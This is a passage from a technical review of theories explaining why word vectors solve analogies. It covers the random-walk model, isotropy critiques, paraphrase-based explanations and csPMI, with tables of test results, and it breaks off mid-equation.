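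This test is lenient, however, because it used short discourse vectors. The length of c times the average length of a word vector was 4. If the vectors have 300 dimensions, the inner product of c with a typical word vector has a standard deviation of 4/√300 = 0.23, so most terms in the sum Z(c) would already lie between 0.8 and 1.26. Even if all word vectors shared a component 30% as long as the average vector, which would clearly violate isotropy, Z(c) would vary by only about 7%.

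The theory also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for the SN vectors. This is probably due in part to the SN training objective, which has no bias terms, so word frequency can only be reflected in the vectors' lengths. The correlation was much weaker for GloVe and word2vec. Arora and colleagues suggest that these methods have more free parameters, which may give their vectors other properties.

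The SN objective fit individual word pairs with an average error of 5%, compared with 17% for PMI. The theory predicts that SN will fit better, because the theory's error is small relative to log p(w, w′) but not relative to PMI. The SN vectors also performed better, so the other results are for them.

For the condition on singular values, the quadratic mean was 34.3 and the smallest value 11, a ratio of 3.1. The table below gives this ratio for each embedding, together with the factor by which the theory says noise should shrink relative to the signal (the ratio times 0.066, taking c₂ as 1 and d as 300). The last four columns show the percentage of analogy questions answered correctly:

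| Vectors | Singular-value ratio | Noise factor | Google, semantic | Google, syntactic | Google, all | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN | 3.1 | 0.21 | 84 | 61 | 71 | 53 |
| GloVe | 1.4 | 0.09 | 85 | 65 | 73 | 57 |
| CBOW | 10.1 | 0.67 | 79 | 71 | 74 | 62 |
| Skip-gram | 3.1 | 0.21 | 73 | 68 | 70 | 57 |

Arora and colleagues describe all four ratios as small constants, consistent with the model. A matrix of purely random Gaussian vectors of this size would have a ratio of about 1.07, and only GloVe comes close to that. The noise factor is a worst case because it treats every singular value as if it were the smallest. The ratios do not predict the scores, since CBOW is the least isotropic of the four but has the highest total on both test sets. Near-isotropy may be enough for analogies to work, but these results do not suggest that greater isotropy helps.

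The SN vectors did about as well as GloVe on semantic questions but worse than all the other vectors on grammatical ones. Arora and colleagues attribute the weaker grammatical results to the model ignoring word order. For example, *thinks* is much more likely than *think* right after *she*, but the random walk cannot represent this.

They also tested the idea that an offset is a shared direction plus noise. The average cosine of 0.51 between offsets and the main direction of their relation had already suggested this. For each question, they collected the 300 nearest neighbours of a and of a*, found the 30 word pairs among them whose offsets were most nearly parallel to a* − a, and replaced a* − a with the main direction of those offsets. This raised the Google score by two points for SN, three for GloVe and four for CBOW and skip-gram. Unlike the clustering method that they called cheating,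 this method doesn't rely on the test asking about the same relation many times.

### Are word vectors isotropic?

Most criticism of the theory concerns its assumptions about the word vectors. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, object that the theory assumes the vectors are known before they are recovered from text, and that they are made by randomly scaling points drawn uniformly from a sphere. Ethayarajh and colleagues repeat the objection.

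The complaint about prior knowledge is weak. With any statistical model of this kind, one assumes that some true parameters produced the data and then checks whether they can be estimated. The complaint about the uniform distribution is much stronger, because random vectors would produce almost no associations between words. In 300 dimensions, the PMI of two independent vectors of squared length 600 has a standard deviation of 2/√300 = 0.12 under the model's formula. A PMI of 1 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean, yet many pairs in real text, such as *cherry* and *pie*, have a PMI above 1.

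Arora and colleagues anticipated this problem and offered two weaker conditions in place of the random draws. The sum Z(c) must be nearly constant for almost all c, and V must resemble a random matrix only in that its smallest singular value is not too small. Both conditions allow words to form clusters, and both can be checked on trained vectors. The PMI formula needs only the condition on Z(c) and the assumptions about the discourse vector. Gittens and colleagues concede in a footnote that vectors with suitable properties would be enough.

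Two premises remain untested. The uniform distribution of the discourse vector over the sphere is hard to check because nobody observes that vector. The factor √(d/n) also depends on how far the noise aligns with V, but Arora and colleagues report no measurement of this alignment. Someone could measure it by taking the log ratios for many pairs in one relation, subtracting their average, and calculating how much of the remainder lies in the space spanned by the word vectors.

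#### Skip-gram vectors lie in a cone

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that SGNS vectors are far from evenly spread. They trained 50-dimensional vectors on text8, with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words and a window of five. They compared the vectors of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, with the average of those vectors. Every vector had a large positive inner product with the average, so the vectors occupy a narrow cone. The context vectors point the opposite way, and almost all inner products between word and context vectors are negative. GloVe vectors show neither pattern.

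The number of negative samples controls the effect. Mimno and Thompson varied k from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each value, and the word vectors moved closer to their common direction as k increased. The window size and the number of dimensions mattered much less. They attribute the cone to the early phase of training. When all inner products are near zero, the model gives every pair a probability of about one half of being real, so the k fake pairs together push k times as hard as the one real pair pulls. The word vectors and context vectors therefore move apart.

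Levy and Goldberg's formula similarly predicts that word vectors and context vectors form two opposed groups, which move further apart as k grows. SGNS trains each inner product toward PMI − log k, and the simplest way to lower every inner product by log k is to add √(log k) to every word vector along one direction and subtract the same amount from every context vector. Pairs that never occur together strengthen the effect, since SGNS pushes their inner products down as well.

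The cone, which Ethayarajh and colleagues cite as evidence against the random-walk theory, shows that raw SGNS vectors are not isotropic. But the condition on Z(c) needs to hold only after we subtract the average vector, because a vector m shared by all words has no effect in the model. Adding m to every word vector multiplies each term exp(v(w)·c) and their sum Z(c) by the same factor, exp(m·c), which leaves every probability unchanged. The shared vector also cancels from every offset. Mimno and Thompson found that subtracting the average made little difference to similarity scores. The correlation with human ratings changed from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. They did not examine whether the vectors are evenly spread afterwards.

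The cone is also compatible with the singular-value ratio of 3.1 that Arora and colleagues measured for skip-gram. A common direction produces one very large singular value, while the noise argument depends on the smallest. Even if the common component made up half of the total squared length, it would raise the quadratic mean of the singular values by only about 40%. The opposed context vectors are a more serious mismatch with the random-walk model, which gives each word a single vector.

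#### The spectrum of PMI is broad

Korchinski and colleagues test isotropy on the PMI table itself. If PMI equals VVᵀ/d and the rows of V spread evenly in all directions, the table has d equal non-zero eigenvalues. The PMI table computed from Wikipedia has broadly distributed eigenvalues, with no cluster of nearly equal ones.

This refutes the strict version of the model, but the weaker conditions can still hold. Suppose the variance of the word vectors differs so much between directions that the standard deviation of these variances is as large as their mean. For a random c, the variance of v(w)·c is a weighted average of the variances in all 300 directions, so it changes by only about √(2/300), or 8%, from one c to another. If the average variance is 1, Z(c) then varies by about 4%. The PMI formula therefore does not require equal eigenvalues.

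The noise argument does not require equal eigenvalues either, although unequal ones weaken it. Eigenvalues of PMI correspond to squared singular values of V, so the SN vectors' singular-value ratio of 3.1 means that the smallest eigenvalue is about a tenth of the average. The bound on the noise is therefore about three times as loose as the factor of 0.066 alone would imply.

Korchinski and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, which the weaker conditions don't answer. The leading eigenvectors of the PMI table have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogy relations, but the random-walk model doesn't constrain the geometry of its space in this way. Its word vectors could satisfy every condition on Z(c) and the singular values without forming any analogies, so the ratio condition has to be added separately. Korchinski and colleagues' attribute model has that condition built in.

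### A random walk over words

In a related theory, the walk moves between the words themselves. Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015), in *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, give each word i a position xᵢ in a semantic space. After word i, the next word is j with probability proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/σ²), so the walk usually moves to a nearby word. As the corpus grows, the logarithm of two words' co-occurrence count approaches the negative squared distance between their positions, apart from a term for each word.

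*Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces* (2016), by Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, replaces the exponential with an unknown function of distance. The result stays the same if the windows are large enough, much as the sum of many random steps tends towards a Gaussian distribution whatever the distribution of the individual steps. Under these assumptions, which don't include isotropy, the true positions are an optimal solution for GloVe and for skip-gram without negative sampling.

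Hashimoto and colleagues point out two flaws in the walk over words as an account of how text arises. First, the next word depends only on the current one, so the topic is lost when the walk reaches a word like *the*. Second, the walk visits a word often only if many others lie near it, so every common word has to be close to all the rest. To fix these flaws, they propose a hidden topic that moves through the space and emits nearby words, with an extra factor for the frequency of words like *the*. This makes their model similar to the one with a discourse vector. The 2016 paper keeps the simpler walk and describes it as a tool for studying how to recover distances, not as a model of language.

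The two theories' formulas are hard to distinguish using co-occurrence counts. One contains −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² and the other contains ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖²/(2d), but both expand into an inner product plus a term for each word, as in GloVe's equation. Their vectors also perform similarly. In the 2015 experiments, vectors that Hashimoto and colleagues fitted directly to squared distances answered 73.7% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 71.7% for GloVe and 73.3% for word2vec.

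The theories explain the parallelograms differently. Hashimoto and colleagues draw their explanation from psychology. In 1973, David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson built a space from people's judgements of how similar words are, and found that the parallelogram rule predicted people's answers to analogy questions. If co-occurrence counts reveal distances in a space like that one, word vectors will have the same parallelograms. In support of this link, PMI correlates at 0.75 with human similarity ratings, and the pattern of nearest neighbours under PMI is mostly what one would expect of points in ordinary space. These results support the idea that PMI measures similarity, but they don't explain why a space of word meanings, in people or in text, should contain parallelograms.

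## Paraphrases as an explanation of vector addition and analogies

Word vectors can also give sensible results when simply added. In the skip-gram vectors of Mikolov and colleagues, *Czech* + *currency* lies close to *koruna*, and *Vietnam* + *capital* lies close to *Hanoi*. In each case one word can replace the other two together, which makes it a paraphrase of them. Paraphrases also suggest a route to analogies. Suppose that *king* paraphrases *man* and *royal*, that *queen* paraphrases *woman* and *royal*, and that the vector of a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors it replaces. Then

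*king* ≈ *man* + *royal* and *queen* ≈ *woman* + *royal*,

and subtracting the first from the second gives *queen* − *king* ≈ *woman* − *man*. What the argument needs is a reason why the vector of a paraphrase should be a sum.

### Paraphrases in the original skip-gram model

Gittens and colleagues looked for that reason in the first version of skip-gram, which had no negative sampling. In that version,

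p(χ|w) = exp(v(w)·c(χ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities of all context words total 1. A set of words has the same meaning as a single word, on their definition, if both have the same distribution of neighbours. Real words never match exactly, so they define the paraphrase of a set S as the word w with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it:

Σ p(χ|S) · log [p(χ|S)/p(χ|w)], summed over all context words χ.

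The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To use this definition, we need the probability of χ near a whole set of words, which skip-gram does not directly provide. But skip-gram treats the neighbours of a word as independent of one another, given that word. With Bayes' rule, this leads to

p(χ|{*man*, *royal*}) ∝ p(χ|*man*) · p(χ|*royal*) / p(χ),

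where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every χ". For a set of m words, the formula multiplies m conditional probabilities and divides by p(χ) to the power m − 1.

Substituting the skip-gram formula turns the right-hand side into

exp((v(*man*) + v(*royal*))·c(χ)) / p(χ).

If all n words are equally common, p(χ) is 1/n for every χ and makes no difference. The set's distribution is then the skip-gram distribution of a word whose vector is v(*man*) + v(*royal*). That word would have a KL divergence of zero from the set, so the sum of the vectors is a perfect paraphrase.

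The vocabulary is unlikely to contain a word with exactly that vector, so Gittens and colleagues choose the word at the smallest angle to it. They justify using the angle by noting that stretching a word's vector changes the probabilities of its context words but not which of them have the highest inner products with it.

### What unequal word frequencies change

Gittens and colleagues assume that all words are equally frequent, which they call unrealistic because word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. Under this law, the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on.

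Because the plain sum leaves out the division by p(χ), it stands for a word surrounded almost entirely by very common words. Suppose *the* makes up 5% of all text and 5% of the neighbours of both *man* and *royal*, while *throne* makes up one in 100,000 words of all text and of the neighbours of *man*, but one in 1,000 of the neighbours of *royal*. The correct formula makes *the* 50 times as likely as *throne* to appear near *man* and *royal* together. Without the division, *the* becomes 250,000 times as likely.

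For the general case, Gittens and colleagues prove that the best paraphrase of a set of words must satisfy d non-linear equations, which require the average context vector of the paraphrase's neighbours to equal that of the set's neighbours. They conclude that solving an analogy would require solving two such systems.

If the paraphrases are exact, analogies can still hold under Zipf's law even though the simple sums do not. This requires that the context vectors allow a vector g for a word w with no influence on its neighbours, so that p(χ|w) = p(χ) for every χ. Then g·c(χ) is log p(χ) plus a constant, and dividing by p(χ) amounts to subtracting g. *King*, the paraphrase of *man* and *royal*, becomes *man* + *royal* − g, and *queen*, the paraphrase of *woman* and *royal*, becomes *woman* + *royal* − g. The g cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

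Negative sampling repairs the sums too. SGNS aims at PMI − log k, and a word without influence has a PMI of zero with every context word, so apart from the shift its vector is zero and there is nothing to subtract. Under the same independence assumption,

PMI(*man*, χ) + PMI(*royal*, χ) = log [p(χ|{*man*, *royal*})/p(χ)] + a constant,

whatever the word frequencies are. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, a doctoral thesis, lists the equal frequencies and the neglect of negative sampling as two separate weaknesses of the argument, but correcting for negative sampling removes both. By Allen's account, Seonwoo and colleagues made that correction in 2019 while keeping the independence assumption.

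Gittens and colleagues also cite a finding by Mikolov and colleagues that sums of word vectors capture combined meanings better when the training text has more even word frequencies. The finding fits their theory, although throwing out frequent words to even out word frequencies has other effects, such as bringing words that were further apart into the same window.

The explanation has two remaining weaknesses. First, it treats the neighbours of a word as independent, although *loan* is much less likely to appear near *bank* if *river* does. Second, it defines a paraphrase as the word with the smallest KL divergence. Some word always meets this definition, even for a set like *carburettor* and *sonnet* that no single word could replace, so the definition doesn't distinguish good paraphrases from bad ones.

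### Paraphrase error and dependence error

Allen and Hospedales drop the independence assumption and keep track of the errors instead. They compare the neighbours of *king* with the words found in windows that contain both *man* and *royal*. The paraphrase error has one entry per context word:

ρ(χ) = log [ p(χ|*king*) / p(χ|{*man*, *royal*}) ].

*King* paraphrases the set if every entry is small. This is stricter than requiring a small KL divergence, which gives little weight to context words that are rare near the set. *King* and the set need not be equally common, because only the proportions of their neighbouring words matter.

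Even a perfect paraphrase does not make the PMI rows add up, because *man* and *royal* may attract or repel each other. Two further errors measure this dependence:

σ(χ) = log [ p({*man*, *royal*}|χ) / (p(*man*|χ) p(*royal*|χ)) ]

τ = log [ p({*man*, *royal*}) / (p(*man*) p(*royal*)) ]

Here p({*man*, *royal*}) is the probability that both words appear in the same window, and τ is positive if this happens more often than expected by chance. The conditional version, σ(χ), compares how often the two words appear together near χ with how often they would if they occurred independently near χ. *Hot* and *dog* have a high τ because they form a common phrase, and σ is probably high for *mustard* because the two words rarely appear near it separately.

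With these definitions,

PMI(*king*, χ) = PMI(*man*, χ) + PMI(*royal*, χ) + ρ(χ) + σ(χ) − τ.

The vector of *king* is therefore close to the sum if *king* is a good paraphrase and the two added words are nearly independent, both overall and near each context word. For SGNS vectors, the sum contains the shift twice but *king* contains it once, which adds an error of log k to every entry.

Inferring a paraphrase from nearby vectors is less certain. *King* could lie near *man* + *royal* without being a paraphrase if ρ, σ and τ happen to cancel, or if the errors fall in the n − d dimensions that the compression discards. Allen and Hospedales consider an accidental cancellation across thousands of context words very unlikely.

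Allen and colleagues also describe the errors geometrically. For each word w, the probabilities p(χ|w) = p(χ) · exp(PMI(w, χ)) must total 1 over all context words χ, so PMI rows lie on a curved surface in n-dimensional space. The sum of two rows usually lies off this surface. In the small Wikipedia table used earlier, adding the row of *cherry* to itself makes the term for *pie* alone 0.91²/0.0437 ≈ 19, above the required total of 1. The dependence errors measure the gap between the sum and the surface, and the paraphrase error is the remaining distance along the surface to the row of an actual word.

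The dependence errors matter in practice because people usually want to combine related words. Allen's thesis describes a 2016 study in which Denis Paperno and Marco Baroni compared the PMI values of adjective–noun phrases with the sums of the two words' PMI values. The correction, σ(χ) − τ, was negative in 92% of the examples, so the sums were systematically too high.

### From paraphrases to analogies

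Addition alone cannot turn *man* into *woman*, because *woman* does not mean "man and something else". Allen and Hospedales therefore allow sets on both sides. They say that a word transformation leads from a to a* if there are two sets of words, W⁺ and W⁻, such that

{a} together with W⁺ paraphrases {a*} together with W⁻.

The words in W⁺ add context to a, and the words in W⁻ add context to a*. Adding words to a* has the same effect as subtracting them from a, just as adding a term to one side of an equation is equivalent to subtracting it from the other. For *man* and *woman*, W⁺ might be {*female*} and W⁻ {*male*}, if windows containing both *man* and *female* have the same other words as windows containing both *woman* and *male*.

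They therefore define "a is to a* as b is to b*" as an analogy if the same W⁺ and W⁻ transform a into a* and b into b*. In the example, *king* with *female* would also have to paraphrase *queen* with *male*.

Someone who wants to apply the definition does not have to search for suitable words. W⁺ = {a*} and W⁻ = {a} always transform a into a*, because both sides are then the same set. With W⁺ = {*woman*} and W⁻ = {*man*}, the step from *man* to *woman* is trivial, and the step from *king* to *queen* requires that

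{*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*man*, *queen*}.

If P is {*king*, *woman*} and Q is {*man*, *queen*}, their theorem for PMI rows is

PMI(*queen*, χ) = PMI(*king*, χ) − PMI(*man*, χ) + PMI(*woman*, χ) + ρ(χ) + [σ_P(χ) − σ_Q(χ)] − [τ_P − τ_Q],

where ρ(χ) = log [p(χ|Q)/p(χ|P)], and σ and τ have the same meaning as before for each pair. Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse C⁺ gives the corresponding equation for word vectors. (These are Allen and Hospedales's signs. Fournier and Dunbar print the last bracket with a plus sign in their equation for PMI and a minus sign in their equation for vectors.)

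The shift log k cancels here because each side of the equation contains two words. The dependence errors also come in matching pairs, so they can be large as long as they are similar. For example, the dependence between *France* and *Rome* might be about as strong as that between *Italy* and *Paris*. This is an advantage over a one-word paraphrase, such as *king* for *man* and *royal*, which has no matching errors to offset σ and τ. Allen and Hospedales prove that the errors can cancel completely, but their only case is the trivial analogy "a is to a* as a is to a*".

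However, the step from the definition to the particular pairs {*king*, *woman*} and {*man*, *queen*} has a gap. If the four words satisfy the definition through *female* and *male*, their PMI rows form a parallelogram up to the dependence errors of the sets that contain *female* and *male*. The theorem also applies to {*king*, *woman*} and {*man*, *queen*}, but with different dependence errors, so the paraphrase error between these pairs must account for the difference. It is small only if the dependence errors nearly cancel in both cases. Allen and Hospedales acknowledge this with the phrase "up to dependence error", but their final corollary states that the paraphrase error is small without repeating the condition.

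### Three assumptions

Allen and Hospedales list three assumptions:

| | Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The context vectors span all d dimensions | Yes, in practice, since n is far larger than d |
| A2 | The map from PMI rows to word vectors approximately preserves sums | Exactly for least squares, only roughly for SGNS |
| A3 | Any small set of words has a positive probability of appearing together in a window | Plausible for unlimited text, but most such counts are zero in a real corpus |

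They do not prove A2 for SGNS. They rely on the link between SGNS and PMI and on the observation that SGNS vectors behave linearly. This linear behavior is close to what they want to explain.

Fournier and Dunbar tested A2 on the small text8 corpus. To make word2vec as similar as possible to a plain factorization of PMI, they used 500 dimensions, drew one negative sample per pair in proportion to word frequency, and did not discard common words. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they compared the trained vector with the one that C⁺ produces from the word's PMI values.

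The average correlation between the two was 0.643, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. *King* had one of the highest correlations, at 0.825, while many words were around 0.55. A correlation of 0.643 means the linear map accounts for about 41% of the variation in a typical word's coordinates. Fournier and Dunbar thought this might be good enough and based their criticism on other results.

The linear map may do somewhat better than this figure suggests. Fournier and Dunbar replaced the infinite PMI values of word pairs that never occur together with 0, the value for unrelated words, whereas SGNS gives such pairs values well below 0. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from these pairs rather than from any curvature in the map.

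The explanation can also be tested with vectors for which A2 holds exactly. If it is right that analogies come from sums of PMI rows, vectors that preserve those sums should solve analogies better. Allen and colleagues' least-squares vectors beat SGNS vectors by 14 points on the Google questions. But they also correlated better with human judgements of similarity (0.79 against 0.70) and relatedness (0.73 against 0.63), so the advantage was not specific to analogies.

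A3 fails badly on text8. Fournier and Dunbar found that only 16% of the word pairs the theory requires for the BATS analogies, such as *king* and *woman*, ever occur together in a window of five words. For the rest, the paraphrase error is undefined. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated empty counts and assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid them. But Fournier and Dunbar's word vectors, trained on this small corpus with the same window, solved the BATS analogies about as well as expected.

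### The joint probabilities cancel

There is a simple reason why vectors can solve analogies without any data on {*king*, *woman*}. By Bayes' rule,

log p(χ|P) = log p(P|χ) − log p(P) + log p(χ),

and the same holds for Q. The paraphrase error is therefore

ρ(χ) = log p(Q|χ) − log p(Q) − log p(P|χ) + log p(P).

The bracket with σ contains log p(P|χ) − log p(Q|χ), and the bracket with τ, including its minus sign, contains −log p(P) + log p(Q). When we add up the errors, every probability that involves two of the four words together appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only probabilities of single words are left:

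ρ(χ) + [σ_P(χ) − σ_Q(χ)] − [τ_P − τ_Q] = log [p(χ|*queen*)/p(χ|*king*)] − log [p(χ|*woman*)/p(χ|*man*)].

The right-hand side is the ratio residual r(χ), the amount by which the four words miss the ratio condition. We could replace p({*king*, *woman*}) with any other positive number and the total would be the same, because the proofs in Allen and Hospedales's appendices start with a difference of PMI values, add and subtract the logarithms of the joint probabilities, and regroup the terms. Allen says in the thesis that these results are identities that hold for any words, so they hold for *king*, *banana*, *slowly* and *Tuesday* as well as for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*.

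In the earlier invented table, *reign* had a residual of −0.69. Here are three ways in which it might occur near the pairs, per 10,000 neighbours:

| *reign* near {*king*, *woman*} | *reign* near {*man*, *queen*} | Paraphrase error | Net dependence error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 15 | 60 | 1.39 | −2.08 | −0.69 |

The first row shows what we would get if the words in each pair were independent and *reign* made up one in 10,000 words of the whole text. In the second row, the paraphrase is perfect for this context word, and in the third it is poor. All three cases give identical PMI rows and so make the same contribution to the word vectors.

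SGNS cannot distinguish the three cases either, because two texts with the same pair counts give it the same training examples, no matter how often three particular words appear together. The paraphrase error can affect the vectors only through the pair counts, so it can at most help us interpret a parallelogram that those counts produced.

This also affects Allen and Hospedales's demonstration with the royal analogy. They calculated the errors from text8 and reported that the total is smallest for *queen*, as they had expected. Since the total is the gap between a candidate's vector and *king* − *man* + *woman*, this result restates that *queen* is the nearest word.

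Whether paraphrase explains the analogy therefore depends on the individual errors as well as their total. If the paraphrase error is small and the dependence errors nearly cancel, windows containing both *king* and *woman* resemble windows containing both *man* and *queen*, and the words in the two pairs are statistically dependent to a similar degree. If the separate errors are large but offset one another, the ratio condition may still hold, but paraphrase is not the reason.

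### Measuring the errors on text8

Fournier and Dunbar measured the split for the 16% of pairs that do occur together. They counted how often each pair appears in a window of five around every possible middle word, which gives error vectors with 71,290 entries. The table shows the lengths of these vectors for five BATS relations, and a ranking that they used to judge the paraphrase error:

| Relation | Paraphrase error | Dependence errors | All errors | Median rank, millions | Mean rank, millions |
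|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular plurals | 177 | 1,006 | 1,032 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| Verbs and past tenses | 126 | 957 | 970 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Adjectives with *un-* | 102 | 856 | 864 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| Countries and capitals | 124 | 749 | 765 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Countries and languages | 176 | 848 | 875 | 1.6 | 9.5 |

The dependence errors are large, even after subtraction. The paraphrase error is much smaller, which seems to favor the theory, but adding it to the dependence errors increased the length of the total error in all 30 relations that Fournier and Dunbar report. The lengths also vary much less between relations than success on the analogy test does.

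These lengths are hard to interpret, however, because so many counts are zero. Where a logarithm was infinite, Fournier and Dunbar substituted the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵ or its negative, about −34.5 or 34.5. A context word that occurs with only one of the two pairs therefore has an entry of size 34.5 in the paraphrase error, whereas a tenfold difference between two positive probabilities gives only 2.3. Twenty-six such words are enough to produce the length of 177 for regular plurals. On a small corpus, the length mostly reflects how many context words occur with only one of the pairs. Rare pairs have few context words, so they can get a low score without being good paraphrases. Adjectives with *un-* have the smallest paraphrase error in the table and by far the worst ranks.

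The figure for the dependence errors has a different problem, which is that a single number, τ_P − τ_Q, contributes to all 71,290 entries. If this difference equals 1, it contributes 267 to the length. A difference of about 3.8 would account for the whole 1,006, and one number repeated in every entry is a much simpler error than thousands of unrelated ones.

The substitutes for infinite values also break the exact cancellation. If a context word occurs near each of the four words but never near both members of either pair, Fournier and Dunbar's rules make its paraphrase error 0 and its two σ terms equal, so only the τ terms remain. The total therefore omits the word's actual ratio residual, which the pair counts would give.

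#### Ranks in the millions

Fournier and Dunbar tested whether the paraphrase error is small enough to pick out the right answer, using the 100 million ordered pairs that the 10,000 most common words can form. For each analogy, they ranked the pairs by their distance from one pair, such as {*king*, *woman*}, and looked up the rank of the pair that completes the analogy. If a small paraphrase error explained why analogies work, that pair should be near the top. Its average rank was between 0.7 million and 52 million, depending on the relation, and 11.9 million for male–female pairs. Fournier and Dunbar concluded that paraphrases do not explain the success of analogies.

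A rank of 1.6 million puts the pair in the closest 2% of 100 million pairs. A random pair would rank 50 million on average. For the inflection and derivation relations, the medians range from 1.5 to 6.8 million, so a typical correct pair is much closer than a random one. The means are worse because a few analogies have extremely bad ranks. In two derivation relations, the mean and the median are identical, as they would be if only one or two analogies had usable counts.

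Being in the closest 2% is still not enough to solve an analogy, because the program is given three of the four words and has to choose the fourth. If 1.6% of 10,000 candidate words fit better than *queen*, 160 words come before it. Fournier and Dunbar checked this more directly by considering only pairs that share a word with the correct pair, and the ranks remained poor, so on text8 the paraphrase error alone cannot select the answer.

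The ranking has its own flaws. It compares two pairs by their values of log p(pair|χ), and the difference between these values contains both the paraphrase error and log [p(Q)/p(P)], which is the same for every χ. This extra term puts a pair further away just because it is more or less common, even though overall frequency does not matter in the definition of a paraphrase. Fournier and Dunbar also write that they kept only positive values of log p(pair|χ), but the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this can't be exactly what they calculated.

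Fournier and Dunbar did not test mismatched pairs either, so we can't tell whether the better-than-chance ranks support the paraphrase theory or only show that a country paired with any capital, even the wrong one, resembles any other such pair.

### How much of the theory survives

Fournier and Dunbar's results count against the claim that analogies succeed because the paraphrase error is small. They are weaker evidence about whether {*king*, *woman*} and {*man*, *queen*} have similar neighbours in English generally. Allen and Hospedales's probabilities describe an ideal source of text, and 17 million words are too few to estimate most of them. A corpus a thousand times larger would contain many more windows with both *king* and *woman*, and far fewer entries would need an arbitrary value in place of infinity.

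Allen's thesis does not reply to Fournier and Dunbar, and *What the Vec?* appeared before their paper. The thesis does recognise the difficulty they ran into. The errors depend on how often three words occur together, so estimates of them suffer from zero counts and sampling error. This is a fair defence against a test on a small corpus, but it also makes the theory hard to confirm, because checking that the paraphrase error is small requires the same counts.

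Allen argues that the errors are part of the explanation. Exact parallelograms would require strong independence between words, so departures from them come from the statistics of text, not from defects in the vectors. This is right, and it improves on theories that predict equality and treat any deviation as noise. But the identity holds for errors of any size, so it does not predict how large they will be for a given relation. Allen accepts that the theory does not explain why the offset method works much better for some kinds of relation than for others, and that some analogies may not fit the definition based on word transformations.

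Allen lists two further limits, both concerning the test. The theory does not explain why the program has to exclude the query words, and it does not justify using the cosine to compare a candidate with the computed point. The need for exclusion is a problem because, if *queen* differs from that point only by small errors, it should be the closest word even when the query words are allowed, but *king* usually is.

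The paraphrase account also doesn't explain what causes the pattern in the text. If windows with *king* and *woman* do resemble windows with *man* and *queen*, something about how people write must make them alike, but neither Gittens and colleagues nor Allen and Hospedales derive the resemblance from anything simpler. We also don't need the paraphrase account to find out whether four PMI rows form a parallelogram. We can use the ratio residual, which requires only pair counts, and these are far more plentiful than counts of three words together.

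## Pair frequencies and distances between word vectors

The ratio residual for *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* requires counts of those four words with every context word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried to use far fewer counts. In the July 2019 version of their paper, they showed that, under certain assumptions, the distance between two word vectors depends only on how often each word occurs and how often the two occur together. The side lengths of an analogy's parallelogram are distances between word vectors, so this result gives conditions for the analogy that mostly involve the pair frequencies of its own four words. A later revision states assumptions that the proofs need and changes two of the arguments, but not the experiments.

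### From counts to distances

Suppose that SGNS vectors fit the shifted PMI table exactly, and that every word's context vector is the same positive multiple of its word vector, c(w) = λv(w). Then

λ‖v(x) − v(y)‖² = (v(x) − v(y))·(c(x) − c(y)) = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y).

The shift log k cancels because the product contains two inner products with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. GloVe's biases cancel for the same reason, so the result covers both methods. The single-word probabilities cancel too, which leaves

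λ‖v(x) − v(y)‖² = log [ p(x, x) p(y, y) / p(x, y)² ].

Two words are therefore close if they occur near each other about as often as each occurs near itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues then assume that p(w, w) = ρp(w), meaning that every word makes up the same share ρ of its own neighbours. This gives

λ‖v(x) − v(y)‖² = 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y),

where csPMI, short for co-occurrence shifted PMI, is

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log p(x|y) + log p(y|x).

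If each of two words makes up 1% of the other's neighbours, their csPMI is 2 log 0.01 = −9.2. The higher the csPMI, the shorter the distance between the two word vectors. In the derivation, csPMI is the part of the squared distance that varies from pair to pair, which gives it the motivation that Allen and Hospedales say it lacks.

### When four words form a parallelogram

In a parallelogram, opposite sides have equal lengths. For *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, this means that

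csPMI(*man*, *woman*) = csPMI(*king*, *queen*) and csPMI(*man*, *king*) = csPMI(*woman*, *queen*).

The csPMI theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues adds a third condition, that the four words' rows in the PMI table lie in one plane. Under their assumptions, the analogy is exact if and only if all three conditions are met.

The third condition matters because in more than two dimensions, four points can have equal opposite sides without forming a parallelogram. A paper parallelogram folded along a diagonal keeps its side lengths but is no longer flat. In a regular tetrahedron, all six distances are equal but opposite edges are at right angles, so if four word vectors formed one, the two offsets in the analogy would have a cosine of zero. Allen and Hospedales raised this objection to the 2018 preprint. It does not apply to the 2019 theorem, which requires the points to be coplanar.

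Even coplanar points can satisfy all three conditions without forming a parallelogram. Let a = (−2, 0), a* = (−1, 1), b = (1, 1) and b* = (2, 0). The distances from a to a* and from b to b* are both √2, and those from a to b and from a* to b* are both √10. But the offsets, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. Ethayarajh and colleagues dismiss such crossed shapes, arguing that one direction would then have to represent both a relation and its opposite. This argument is semantic rather than geometric, and it doesn't clearly cover this example because the offsets aren't opposite.

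The two diagonals would settle the matter. For any four points in any number of dimensions, the offset error e = (b* − b) − (a* − a) satisfies

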